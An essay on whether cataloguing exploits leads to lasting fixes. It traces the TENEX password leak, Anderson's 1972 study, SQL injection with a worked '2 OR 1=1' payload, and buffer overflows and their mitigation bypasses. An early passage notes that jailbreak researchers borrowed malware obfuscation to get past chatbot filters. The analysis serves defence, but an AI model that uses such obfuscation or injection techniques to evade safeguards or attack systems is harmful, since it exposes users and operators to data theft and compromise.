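# When cataloguing individual exploits leads a field to lasting fixes, and when it does not

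## What an exploit catalogue is and what counts as a lasting fix

An exploit catalogue is the published record of attacks on one kind of system, together with the surveys and classifications that researchers build on it. Computer security has many. They grow because researchers tend to publish attacks one at a time. Someone finds a way to make a database or a processor misbehave and writes it up, and some months later someone else publishes a closely related attack.

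What happens after exploits are catalogued differs a good deal from field to field. Engineers found changes that blocked some whole families of attacks wherever they applied them, while for other flaws they issued patches for years and attackers soon bypassed each one. Four histories cover much of the range: SQL injection (database commands smuggled in through ordinary input), memory corruption (input that overwrites parts of memory it should never reach), speculative execution attacks (which read secrets from the traces of work a processor does ahead of time) and adversarial examples (inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies them). Engineers knew some of the fixes before anyone had compiled the attacks, so whether a catalogue led to a fix needs checking case by case.

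The question now bears on research into jailbreaks, which are inputs that users write to get an AI model to produce what its developers trained or configured it to refuse. Papers on jailbreaks often take the familiar form of describing one technique at a time. Some researchers drew on older security work early. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), a survey, describes a group that borrowed obfuscation from malware writers, who alter a program so that scanners no longer recognise it, and applied it to the filters around chatbots. Defences have had trouble with kinds of attack their builders did not plan for, and *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) lists poor generalisation across attack types among their limits. Researchers disagree about whether publishing one more jailbreak brings a lasting fix any closer.

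### The terms, in one example

In the 1970s, TENEX, an operating system that let many people share one computer, compared a submitted password with the stored one a character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) explained how this let an attacker discover passwords. TENEX divided memory into pages, and a user's program could find out whether the system had touched a particular page of the program's own memory. An attacker could place a guess so that the character being tested was at the end of one page, with an empty page after it. If the system went on to touch the empty page, the character was right. If it did not, the attacker changed the character and tried again. With 64 possible characters, guessing a password of N characters should take on the order of 64^N attempts, but this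 method took on the order of 64 × N. For eight characters, that is about 512 attempts instead of some 281 trillion.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system that lets someone break a rule the system should enforce. Here the flaw was that the checker's behaviour depended on how much of the guess was right, and that users could observe the difference. The page-boundary procedure was an *exploit*, a concrete input or procedure that uses a vulnerability. Abbott and colleagues also mention timing the checker very precisely, since a guess that fails later takes longer to reject. This is a *variant*, a new exploit that relies on the same flaw.

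A *mitigation* makes exploits harder or less damaging but leaves the flaw in place. If the TENEX operators had allowed only five wrong guesses a day, for example, the attacker would have needed up to three months or so, but the leak would have remained. A *class fix* rules out every variant of a flaw, including those nobody has found yet, wherever people apply it. The actual repair to TENEX made the checker read the whole submitted password, even after a mismatch. This closes the page-boundary exploit, but it closes the timing variant only if the checker also takes the same time to reject every wrong guess, which reading the whole password does not guarantee.

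To tell whether a repair covers the class, the defender needs a *security property*, a statement of what must never happen that anyone can check without a list of known attacks. For the password checker, the property might be that a rejected guess must never reveal anything except that it was wrong. The defender also needs an *enforcement point*, a component they control, with specified behaviour, where they can impose the property. In TENEX, this was the checking routine. Finally, the defender needs a *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what attackers can see and change and what resources they have. A designer who assumed that attackers could only type at a terminal would have found nothing wrong with the checker, but it was vulnerable to attackers who could run programs and watch their own memory.

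### Finding a fix, proving it and deploying it

When people call a security problem solved, they may mean that someone has found a fix, that someone has proved the fix covers the whole class of exploits, or that the affected systems have the fix. These events can be decades apart, and each leaves different evidence.

The date when a fix was found is the easiest to establish, because there is a description of the change in a paper or a manual, or a working system that already has it.

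*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, divides proving a system secure into two parts: a proof that the design, taken as a model, is secure, and a demonstration that the system as built corresponds to the model. Either part can go wrong. Abbott and colleagues pointed out that one could have proved the TENEX password checker and the page-handling code each correct, even though together they leaked the password. A proof also covers only the version examined. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) records an operating system from the manufacturer DEC that passed a formal government security evaluation and then acquired a new flaw in a later release. Where no formal proof exists, the next best evidence is a long run of failed attempts by attackers who know exactly how the defence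 works.

One observes deployment by counting installed systems. It can be very quick. When the RISOS project's study of TENEX found a flaw that let a user take over the whole machine, programmers patched it that afternoon and sent the patch to every TENEX site over the ARPA network the same day. At the other extreme, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* points out, Anderson's study clearly described the buffer overflow (input that overruns the memory reserved for it) decades before compilers and operating systems commonly defended against it.

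### What a catalogue can contribute

A published exploit shows that a flaw is real. Anderson's panel found that the designers of commercial systems had dismissed the idea of a deliberate attacker as unrealistic, and a working break-in makes that view hard to defend.

A collection of exploits can also serve as a test set for defences. Partly for this reason, *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* proposes building on the CVE list, a public register of known software flaws, to improve the tools that scan code for weaknesses. However, a tool that catches every flaw on the list may still miss new ones.

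A catalogue can also provide evidence of a common cause. Abbott and colleagues describe a program that asks for data from a disk or tape and ends before the data arrive. On several systems, the memory it had occupied then stayed reserved until someone restarted the machine. The systems came from different manufacturers, so the cause was probably an assumption their designers shared. If the account of the cause is right, people should also be able to use it to predict variants nobody has seen, in places where nobody has looked. Prediction is the most demanding test of a catalogue because the predictions can turn out false.

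Finally, a catalogue provides counts that can justify spending. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) argued that knowing how many instances of a class exist suggests where to concentrate effort. But the counts need careful interpretation. Landwehr and colleagues warned that a system was usually missing from their own collection because people had tested it less thoroughly or documented its flaws less openly.

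These contributions help at different stages. Successful predictions and evidence of a common cause help people find a fix. Test sets help only a little in proving that a fix covers a whole class of exploits, because they can refute that claim but cannot establish it. Demonstrations and counts mostly help get a known fix funded. A catalogue may therefore have sped up a fix's adoption without contributing to its discovery.

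### The Air Force study of 1972

The argument over whether finding holes leads to lasting fixes is about as old as computer security. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, but no commercial operating system could keep them apart. The Air Force therefore ran separate computers for separate jobs, or scheduled secret work at night with the terminals disconnected. Anderson's panel estimated that this wasted about $100 million a year.

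The usual way to assess a system was to send in a "tiger team", a group of specialists who tried to break it. Every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson objected that such a team could reveal flaws, but if it ever failed to break in, the system's security would still be unknown. Fixing the flaws these teams found did not make systems secure either. After one successful break-in, the owner and manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to it, which took 10 to 15 person-years including testing, but a second team got in with less than a week of one person's work.

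The panel set out the economics in estimates per system:

| State of the system | Cost to the owner | Cost to break in |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts rewritten | $1.5 to 2.5 million | at least $100,000 |
| Redesigned and rewritten | about $10 million | "blocked" |

On these figures, spending $500,000 on repairs raises the attacker's cost by $5,000. The real increase may be smaller, since the $8,000 figure allows up to three months to find a remaining hole and the real team needed days. The "blocked" entry in the bottom row is more doubtful, because it was a forecast and the panel itself said that no commercial system of the time met the conditions for it.

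The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The lasting part of the study is the three conditions it set for this monitor. It must be tamper-proof, it must check every access, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Such a monitor is an enforcement point in the full sense, and analysts could use the conditions to reject a system without finding a new exploit. Honeywell's GCOS III suspended its memory checks while the operating system was working on a user's behalf, so some accesses went unchecked. It also had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson relied on the record of successful break-ins only for the tampering condition.

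The exploits played a modest role, showing that the danger was real and that repair did not work. The proposed fix came from thinking about how to control access. Some of the best existing hardware for that fix, in machines such as Multics, had come about partly for reasons unrelated to security.

Anderson also called patching "futile" for only one purpose, keeping users of different clearances apart on the same machine, and left open whether rewriting selected parts of a system might be worth the money. Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues argued in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* that break-in tests were a cost-effective way to improve existing systems until new designs such as security kernels (the software core of a reference monitor) arrived. The two positions are compatible, because an operator who has to run a system next month has good reason to patch it even if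 no amount of patching will make it secure.

### Collecting flaws in search of patterns

Two projects in the mid-1970s tried to learn more from security holes than how to repair each one. Both received funding from ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and started from the observation that the same mistakes kept appearing in unrelated systems.

Abbott and colleagues wrote their report as part of RISOS (Research in Secured Operating Systems) at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory. They hoped that classifying flaws would help people understand them more clearly and analyse new systems. They studied three operating systems and sorted the flaws into seven categories, including incomplete checking of the values a user's program passes to the system, and confidential data left in memory that users can read. They concluded that there were few basic flaws, 15 at most, and that the flaws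 recurred because machines and operating systems had similar designs.

Some of the categories come close to being security properties. One covers cases in which the system checks a value and uses it a moment later, after the user has had time to change it. The corresponding property is that nothing may alter a value between the check and the use. Other categories are much looser. "Exploitable logic error" includes an arithmetic overflow that let a user seize control of TENEX, a circular memory map that left a process hanging for ever, and a wrongly chosen instruction that could crash the machine. These have little in common except that each was a programmer's mistake, and no single change would prevent all of them.

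In the foreword, Dennis Branstad and Theodore Linden told readers to expect that correcting the flaws on the project's list would reduce the number of ways into a system but not eliminate them. Abbott and colleagues judged that adding security to a finished system worked poorly because changes often introduced subtle new problems, and that some flaws could be fixed only by redesigning the entire system. Anderson had reached a similar conclusion four years earlier without categorizing flaws.

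The Protection Analysis project, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, was more ambitious. Bisbey and Hollingworth, in *Protection Analysis*, its final report, gave the aim as making the search for flaws depend as little as possible on the skill and motivation of the people doing it, with automation where they could manage it. Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek (1975), in *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation*, set out the method. It starts from a "raw error". In one of them, a system routine for printing the contents of memory loaded a helper module by name, and a user who gave a program the same name got that program run with the system's privileges. The researchers reduced this to three conditions:

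- one system routine asks another for the module with a certain name;
- it is critical that the module is the genuine one;
- neither routine verifies that it is.

They then replaced the particular names with general terms so that the pattern could guide a search through other systems. The set of conditions had to be minimal, meaning that removing any one of them removes the error. A good pattern therefore shows which conditions a repair could remove.

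The method had some success. The team applied a pattern to parts of Multics and found several previously unknown errors, an early case of using a catalogue to predict unseen variants. People with no experience of this work could find errors once they had a pattern to follow. The researchers also knew of an error three instructions away from one that someone had already corrected, which shows how narrowly people can patch. But they called the tool they wanted, a program that could find the flaws in any operating system, "clearly out of reach", because no general model existed into which they could translate the relevant parts of different systems.

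Landwehr and colleagues' 1994 assessment of the project was not very encouraging. The project had recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems and reduced ten categories to four, but the technique was hard to automate. The researchers never published the database, and it no longer exists. Researchers turned to methods of building systems without such errors. Landwehr and colleagues attribute this shift to wider experience with "penetrate and patch", which in most cases never ended, sometimes introduced new flaws, and had to leave some flaws in place because the system depended on them to work.

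They had a more modest aim for their own collection, which was to leave an understandable record. It documents 50 flaws, all already public, and records how each got into the system, when, and where it sits. They traced 22 of the 50 to the requirements, specification or design stage. That fits Anderson's insistence on design but supports it only weakly, because the sample was not representative and they warned against drawing strong conclusions from it.

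Two years later Bishop and Bailey found a more basic problem with the earlier schemes they reviewed, including RISOS and Protection Analysis. Using two security flaws as examples, they showed that each scheme allowed the same flaw to be classified in more than one way. If a flaw's category depends on who sorts it, the counts in each category mean less, and the category may not identify a cause that someone could remove. In *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, Bishop (1999) proposed breaking vulnerabilities down into small "primitive conditions" instead. He hypothesised that preventing these conditions would prevent vulnerabilities that nobody yet knows exist. This is the idea of a class fix, and the primitive conditions resemble the minimal sets of conditions that Carlstedt and colleagues described in 1975.

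## SQL injection: one definition that covers every variant

SQL injection is one of the clearest cases in which Bishop's idea works, because almost all of its variants depend on the same condition.

Most websites keep their data in a database and fetch it with queries written in SQL, a language for database commands. A program on the web server often builds the query by joining fixed text to whatever the visitor typed, then sends the result to the database as one string. The database has no way to distinguish the programmer's text from the visitor's.

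Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), give the example of an online store that lists a customer's saved credit cards. The visitor supplies a name and a card type, which is a number. For John and type 2, the program builds this query:

```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2
```

Suppose the visitor sends `2 OR 1=1` as the card type. The query now ends in `cardtype=2 OR 1=1`. To work out what a query means, a database parses it, which means arranging its parts in a tree according to the grammar of SQL. AND binds more tightly than OR, so the condition has this tree:

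```
OR
├── AND
│   ├── uname = 'John'
│   └── cardtype = 2
└── 1 = 1
```

Every row in the table satisfies `1 = 1`, so the store displays every card number it holds. The programmer had tried to prevent injection by doubling each single quote in the input, which stops a visitor from ending a piece of quoted text early. But SQL puts no quotes around numbers, and this attack contains no single quotes to double.

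In the harmless query, the visitor's `2` is a single leaf of the tree. In the attack, the visitor's input supplies part of the left branch, all of the right branch, and the OR that joins them, so no branch contains the whole input and nothing else.

With a parameterised query, the programmer writes `uname=? AND cardtype=?` and sends the two values separately. The question marks are placeholders, or bind variables, that can only hold values, so the programmer's text alone determines the parse tree. If the visitor sends `2 OR 1=1`, the whole input becomes the second value. Some databases will reject it because it is not a number and others will try to compare it with the card types, but none will treat its OR as an operator. The database's own parser enforces the security property that input only ever acts as a value.

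### The first article already contained the fix

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, gave the first public account of the attack. Rain.forest.puppy was an alias of Jeff Forristal (Kerner, 2013, *Jeff Forristal, also known by the alias Rain Forrest Puppy*). Forristal was working with Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5, which accepted several commands in one string, so a visitor could append a command to the programmer's. A colleague had told Microsoft about this, and by Forristal's account the company answered that it was not a problem.

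The article already included the trick with numbers. One of Microsoft's page formats doubled single quotes automatically, and Forristal got around this by attacking a field that held a phone number. He advised programmers to double the quotes in text and to check that numbers contained only digits. "Best of all", he wrote, they should avoid raw SQL in web applications and instead pass the visitor's input as parameters to stored procedures (routines kept inside the database).

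The product he attacked therefore supported parameters before anyone had published an attack on it. The catalogue of SQL injection exploits cannot have produced this fix, because the first entry in the catalogue already included it.

Later entries did show how unreliable the other advice was. Five months after the *Phrack* article, *NT ODBC Remote Compromise* (Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, 1999) reported that Jet, the engine behind Microsoft Access, treated anything between two vertical bars as program code. This happened even inside correctly quoted text, so an attacker could run operating-system commands through an input field. Microsoft had documented the feature, but few people knew about it, and escaping works only if the programmer knows every character that the database treats specially.

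People nevertheless kept thinking of the problem in terms of characters. In October 2002, MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE list, still counted SQL injection under "metachar", a group for flaws in which programs failed to quote special characters (MITRE, 2002). The name suggests finding dangerous characters and neutralising them, and many programmers took that approach.

Even simple checks went wrong. Wassermann and Su, in *Sound and Precise Analysis of Web Applications for Injection Vulnerabilities* (2007), found a faulty one in Utopia News Pro, a program for managing news sites. Its programmer meant to accept only numeric user IDs, but the check accepted any text containing a digit. An attacker could send a digit followed by a command to delete the table of users.

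### Seven types of attack

By 2006 there were enough attacks for a survey. Halfond, Viegas and Orso, in *A Classification of SQL Injection Attacks and Countermeasures*, complained that many people who built defences knew only some of the attacks, and sorted those known at the time into seven types:

- **Tautology:** the input makes a condition true for every row, as `2 OR 1=1` does.
- **Illegal or logically incorrect query:** the input provokes an error message that reveals table names or data.
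- **Union query:** the input adds a second search, so that the results include data from another table.
- **Piggy-backed query:** the input adds a separate command, for example to delete a table.
- **Stored procedure:** the input makes the database run one of its stored routines, some of which can reach the operating system.
- **Inference:** the attacker asks true-or-false questions and reads the answers from changes in the page or delays in the response.
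- **Alternate encoding:** the attacker writes one of the other attacks in a different character code so that filters miss it.

These types overlap, much as the categories in older schemes did. Alternate encoding is a way to hide other attacks, and the example for the stored-procedure type works by piggy-backing a command. The list is therefore a weak explanation of SQL injection, but it served well as a test set. Halfond and colleagues compared 17 proposed tools and techniques against it, mostly by reasoning about the designs because they had no working copy of most of the tools. The table shows six tools that inspect queries while the application runs.

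| Tool | How it judges a query | Types fully stopped (of 7) | Stops alternate encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tautology-checker | looks for conditions that are always true | 1 | no |
| SQLrand | gives SQL keywords secret spellings that attackers do not know | 4 | no |
| CSSE | tracks each character of input and rejects certain uses of it as SQL | 5 | no |
| AMNESIA, SQLGuard, SQLCHECK | compare the query with a model of the queries the programmer intended | 6 | yes |

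The tautology checker, an earlier project of Wassermann and Su's, is an exception because it examines the application's code in advance. It shows that a defence against one known variant can work well and still leave the other six types untouched. AMNESIA, SQLGuard and SQLCHECK cope with alternate encodings because they interpret a query the way the database will, so nobody has to give them a list of encodings. None of the six tools stops the stored-procedure type, because the database can assemble a query internally, where the tool cannot inspect it.

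Halfond and colleagues also listed two "pseudo-remedies", popular advice that they considered unreliable. One was to search input for SQL keywords and operators, which blocks harmless text and names such as O'Brian. The other was to use stored procedures or prepared statements, even though prepared statements are the usual way to send a parameterised query. In their example, a stored procedure safely receives a login name, a password and a PIN as parameters, but recreates the flaw by joining them into a string and running it as a query. A programmer can make the same mistake with a prepared statement by joining input into its text before preparing it.

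This objection concerns how people use parameters. A parameter protects the value it carries wherever the programmer passes it on as a value, but it doesn't protect input that the programmer joins into the query another way. Sometimes programmers can't use a parameter, because a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists a critical flaw from February 2026 in the business-management program FacturaScripts. The flaw is in the ORDER BY clause, which names the columns to sort by, so a programmer needs another safeguard there, such as choosing the column from a fixed list.

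### Defining the attack

Su and Wassermann wanted a definition of SQL injection that did not depend on examples. In every legitimate query they had seen, each piece of input filled exactly one branch of the parse tree, and in every malicious query some piece did not. They therefore defined injection as input changing the syntactic structure of the rest of the query. The catalogue helped by supplying the cases they generalised from.

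Their 2007 paper has a compact version in symbols. Write the query as σ₁σ₂σ₃, where σ₂ is the visitor's input and σ₁ and σ₃ are the text on either side. Let S be the symbol from which the grammar generates every complete query, and let ⇒* mean "can expand into". The input is *syntactically confined* if the grammar has some unit X, such as a number or a condition, for which

S ⇒* σ₁Xσ₃ ⇒* σ₁σ₂σ₃

An input is confined if one could replace it in the query with a single grammatical unit that expands back into the input. A query is an attack if any of its inputs is not confined. In the store example, the unit after `cardtype=` must be a value, and no value expands into `2 OR 1=1`. The 2006 version also lets the programmer choose a set U of permitted units, for instance numbers and text but not whole conditions.

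SQLCHECK, their tool, enforces the definition in four steps:

1. It puts a marker before and after each piece of input, and the markers travel with the input into the query.
2. From the grammar of SQL it builds an augmented grammar, in which a pair of markers may surround a single unit from U and nothing else. It does this once, in advance.
3. It intercepts each query on the way to the database and tries to parse it with the augmented grammar.
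4. If the query parses, it removes the markers and sends the query on. Otherwise it blocks the query.

Su and Wassermann proved that this procedure lets a query through if and only if the query is valid SQL and not an attack under their definition. If a query is valid and not an attack, each input forms a single unit from U. The augmented grammar allows markers around such units, so the marked query parses. In an attack, at least one input does not form a single unit from U. The grammar has no rule that allows markers around that input, so the marked query fails to parse.

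The guarantee holds only if someone marks every input and checks every query, which Su and Wassermann left to the programmer. The checker's grammar must also match the database's. A checker with a standard SQL grammar would have let the 1999 Jet attack through, because it would have parsed the whole input as one piece of quoted text.

Su and Wassermann tested SQLCHECK on five web applications, each written in two programming languages, using lists of inputs that Halfond and Orso had compiled from security advisories and other published sources. It blocked all 36,848 attacks, allowed all 7,648 legitimate requests, and took about 3 milliseconds per query. Given the proof, the result mainly shows that Su and Wassermann had programmed the tool correctly.

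Su and Wassermann pointed out that their test did not cover adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. They also noted that such an attacker could try every possible marker, because the markers were random four-letter strings and there were fewer than 400,000 to choose from. As a repair, they described finding and neutralising any markers in the input.

### A dispute about the definition

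Ray and Ligatti argued in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012) that the definition misses some attacks and flags some harmless input. If a visitor enters `exit()` where the program expects a PIN, the input is confined because a function call is a complete grammatical unit. The definition therefore allows it, even though the visitor has made the database run a function. Another program might take a file name and an extension from the visitor and join them with a dot inside one quoted string. Neither input fills a whole unit, so SQLCHECK reports an attack where there is none.

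A programmer could exclude function calls from U, but Ray and Ligatti doubted that programmers would know exactly which units to exclude. One of Halfond and colleagues' examples supports this doubt. The attacker provokes an error message by filling the PIN field with a single conversion function that has a search inside it. Halfond and colleagues credited SQLCHECK with stopping all attacks of this type, but whether it stops this one depends on the programmer's choice of U.

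Ray and Ligatti proposed asking instead whether the input acts as code. They count only closed values as harmless, meaning items such as a number or a piece of text that the database doesn't need to evaluate further. By their definition, an injection attack occurs when any character copied from untrusted input ends up outside a closed value. SQLCHECK's definition agrees with theirs on three of their 11 example queries. By their standard, it misses seven attacks and raises one false alarm on the other eight. They picked the examples to expose such differences, so these counts are weak evidence of how often the definitions disagree in practice.

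The new definition is harder to enforce. Ray and Ligatti proved that detecting these attacks precisely requires tracking the input through the program as it runs. Earlier researchers had found that tracking input in this detail could slow programs by thousands of percent. The definition also covers input that programmers mean to allow, such as the SQL that users enter into database administration tools.

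Parameterised queries satisfy both definitions because each parameter is a single unit of the grammar and a closed value. With parameters, `exit()` is just a wrong PIN, and the program can join the file name and extension first and pass the result as one value. Programmers had this dependable fix long before researchers agreed on what it prevented. The definitions mattered more for judging the other defences, which people needed for the large amount of existing code that built queries by joining strings.

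### Adoption

In 2006, eight years after Forristal's advice, SQL injection was the second most frequently reported type of vulnerability and accounted for 14% of reports, according to Wassermann and Su. Dark Reading's *Beware of the Quiet Ones* gives 13.6%, from an updated MITRE report. Christey and Martin (2007), who wrote that report, warned that the data came from an uncontrolled population. The share depends on what researchers were looking for as well as how many flaws existed.

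Part of the delay came from the tools programmers used. Wassermann and Su noted that PHP, then the most popular language for web scripting, generally offered only strings for communicating with a database. Joining strings was therefore the obvious way to build a query. Halfond and colleagues added that repairing old code took a lot of work and that programmers who tried to check their inputs often missed some.

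David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is now "rarely seen in websites". He credits better defaults and approaches, which he says followed a decade of compromises and data leaks. If he is right, the damage from real attacks did much to get the fix adopted, and it is hard to say how much published research added.

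Other evidence looks much worse. In March 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert urging software makers to eliminate SQL injection, after criminals had used such a flaw in a file-transfer product to steal data from many organisations. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third the year before.

The ranking and the NCSC's statement describe different things. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the list draws on 39,080 vulnerability records. A flaw in a little-used program can add a record just as a flaw in a popular one can, while flaws in a website built for a single company may never appear. SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000 in a year, but total records also grew, and MITRE says changes in how people classify flaws contributed. Only four of the SQL injection records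 were in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, compared with 20 for operating-system command injection. SQL injection could therefore be rare on websites and still common in new vulnerability reports, although David C gives no count to support "rarely".

CISA returned to the subject in August 2026 with a review of two years of vulnerabilities. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA found a small group of avoidable coding errors, including injection flaws, accounted for a disproportionate share of real attacks. CISA attributed the survival of these old mistakes to software companies' culture and slow adoption of safer design, rather than to an unsolved technical problem.

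## Memory corruption: a known fix delayed by its cost

A programmer can repair an injectable SQL query by rewriting a line or two. Memory corruption also has a fix that removes the whole class of bugs, and it is decades older than the one for SQL injection. But for most of its history, the memory corruption fix either made programs much slower or required people to rewrite them in another language.

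When a program calls a function, it sets aside space for it in a part of memory called the stack. This space holds the function's variables and the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the function ends. Suppose a function written in C reserves 16 bytes for a user's name:

```
| name (16 bytes) | saved value (8 bytes) | return address (8 bytes) |
```

C does not check whether a name fits. If the programmer doesn't check either, an attacker can take over the program with a *buffer overflow*:

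1. The attacker sends 32 bytes, and the first 16 fill the space for the name.
2. The next 8 bytes overwrite the saved value, and the last 8 replace the return address.
3. When the function ends, the processor jumps to the new address.
4. In the classic attack, this address leads back to the attacker's input, which contains machine instructions, and the processor runs them.

In *Eternal War in Memory* (2014), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory error. In a *spatial* error, such as this one, the program uses a pointer (a stored memory address) that points outside the object it belongs to. In a *temporal* error, the program uses a pointer to an object it has already deleted. By then it may have reused the memory for an attacker's input. If the deleted object held a function's address, the program may instead read an address from the input and jump there.

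*Memory safety* means that a program has neither kind of error, so every memory access stays inside an object that still exists.

### Bounds checks before the famous attack

Some programming languages enforce this property by forbidding arithmetic on pointers, checking every array access against the array's bounds, and automatically deleting objects when the program no longer needs them.

Elias Levy, writing as Aleph One, published the best-known article on the attack, *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit*, in *Phrack* in November 1996. Bounds checks were much older. When Adam Shostack asked for early records on Shostack + Friends Blog, one reader pointed to the manual of the Burroughs B5500, a 1960s mainframe, which lists an "invalid index" interrupt that ended the offending job. Another remembered that WATFOR and WATFIV, Fortran compilers for students, checked array bounds automatically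 in the late 1970s. Those checks had a gap for arrays passed between routines, which some students used to run their own instructions.

A check meant to catch programmers' mistakes also stops deliberate overflows. A third reader looked up the Burroughs manual and objected that it doesn't warn about attackers, but that omission matters much less for the history of the fix than for the history of the attack.

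The attack was already known by 1996. Anderson's panel had described it in 1972, and in 1988 Robert Morris's Internet worm spread through an overflow in a common network program.

Programmers kept using C and its successor C++ because these languages gave them direct control over memory and produced fast programs. Researchers later found a way to add memory safety to C. Two tools, SoftBound and CETS, together record the bounds of the object each pointer belongs to, along with an identifier that becomes invalid when the program deletes the object. The program checks both whenever it uses the pointer. Formal proofs show that the tools prevent spatial and temporal errors, but Szekeres and colleagues reported that they make programs take two to four times as long to run. Szekeres and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to rewrite the billions of lines of C and C++ in use.

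### Attacks and mitigations

Defenders who could not afford to prevent memory errors tried to stop attackers from profiting from them. Szekeres and colleagues break the usual attack into six steps:

1. A pointer becomes invalid.
2. The program reads or writes through it.
3. This changes a code pointer, such as a return address.
4. The new value is the address of something the attacker wants to run.
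5. The program jumps to that address.
6. The code there runs.

Memory safety stops the attack within the first two steps. The mitigations act later, and each depends on an assumption about what an attacker has to do. *Memory Errors* (van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, 2012) traces how attackers got around the mitigations.

In 1997 Alexander Peslyak, known as Solar Designer, released a Linux patch that kept the processor from running anything stored on the stack. The defense relied on attackers having to supply their own code. A few months later he published an attack that instead pointed the return address at a function in the standard C library, which most programs already load.

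At about the same time, Cowan and colleagues released StackGuard, which puts a hard-to-guess value called a *canary* next to the return address and checks it before the function returns. An overflow that runs up to the return address also changes the canary. This defence relied on attackers having no other way to reach the return address. But an overflow can instead change a pointer, and if the program later writes through that pointer, it can overwrite the return address and leave the canary intact. On Windows, David Litchfield used the failed canary check itself to gain control, by overwriting the address of a routine that ran after it. Attackers also turned to the heap, where programs keep longer-lived objects and there are no return addresses for canaries to protect.

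The PaX project extended Peslyak's idea in 2000 by making all data non-executable, and by about 2005 the major operating systems were adopting similar protection. Attackers could still reuse existing code. In 2005 Krahmer used short snippets instead of whole library functions, and Hovav Shacham's 2007 paper is the standard reference for the general method, *return-oriented programming*. The attacker finds short runs of instructions that end in a return, then fills the stack with their addresses. Each return starts the next snippet, so the list of addresses works as a program made entirely of the victim's own code.

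To reuse code, an attacker has to know where it is. *Address space layout randomisation*, which PaX introduced in 2001, loads parts of a program at different places each time it starts. It works only if attackers can neither guess nor discover the locations. On 32-bit machines there were so few possible positions that attackers could try them all. Most systems also moved each region of memory as a block, so one leaked address revealed where everything else in that region was. Attackers could obtain leaks more easily as browsers and other programs began to run scripts supplied by outsiders.

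*Control-flow integrity*, which Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2005, works even if the attacker knows every address. The compiler determines where each indirect jump, call or return may lead and adds a check before it. Return-oriented programming usually fails this check because its snippets can start in the middle of a function. But the check is only as strict as its list of permitted destinations, and practical versions often allowed a jump to any function that the program might call through a pointer.

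Control-flow integrity also doesn't stop *data-only attacks*, which change a program's data without diverting it from its normal paths. Suppose a program records in a variable whether the user is an administrator. An overflow can set that variable to "true", and the program then follows its normal path to the privileged operation. Van der Veen and colleagues describe a real attack of this kind on the Exim mail server. Canaries, non-executable memory and address randomisation all failed to detect it. *Data-flow integrity* can catch such attacks by checking, at each read, which instruction last wrote the value.

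The table gives Szekeres and colleagues' rough worst-case estimates of what each defence costs.

| Defence | Step where it acts | Slowdown | Widely used in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 6 | under 1% | yes |
| Canaries | 5 | under 5% | yes |
| Address randomisation | 4 | under 10% | yes |
| Control-flow integrity | 5 | 10–45% | no |
| Data-flow integrity | 5 | 100–200% | no |
| Full memory safety for C | 1–2 | 100–300% | no |

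Only the approach in the last row had no known weakness, and it slowed programs the most. Compatibility was also an obstacle. Some techniques with slowdowns of 10 to 25% went unused because the programs they protected did not work properly with ordinary shared libraries.

### Did publishing the attack bring the defences?

Shostack believes that Levy's article led to the defences in compilers and operating systems, and that people would have been worse off if the problem had been left to "fester in secret". The timing fits his account. According to van der Veen and colleagues, hardly anyone discussed countermeasures before Levy's article and an earlier private note by Peiter Zatko, and Peslyak's patch came out the year after Levy's article. A reader of the Shostack + Friends Blog added that older descriptions had not made clear how easily an overflow could give an attacker control.

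The same reader had the impression that the article caused a tremendous increase in attacks, and saw no obvious way to tell whether the article or the attacks had prompted the defences. Another reader pointed out that Gene Spafford and others had already written about overflows after the Morris worm. If publication were enough, those accounts should have had a similar effect. Shostack's reply, which can't be tested, was that if a tutorial like Levy's had come out in 1985, most of the defences would have been in place when the Internet arrived.

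I would make a narrower claim than Shostack does. The article probably sped up work on mitigations by showing how serious the flaw was. It did not produce the fix for the whole class of flaws, which already existed and which most C programmers still did not use 18 years later.

### Fifteen years of counts

A second argument for cataloguing exploits is that the number of memory flaws justified a change of programming language. By 2012, Van der Veen and colleagues had tracked about 15 years of public records. Reports of memory errors rose almost steadily until 2007 and then fell, but the number of published exploits kept growing. They suspected that researchers had begun to sell some flaws or report them privately. Memory errors accounted for almost 20% of reports, a share that had barely changed over the period. Criminals relied on them even more, and 66 of the 104 exploits in eight ready-made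 attack kits used memory errors.

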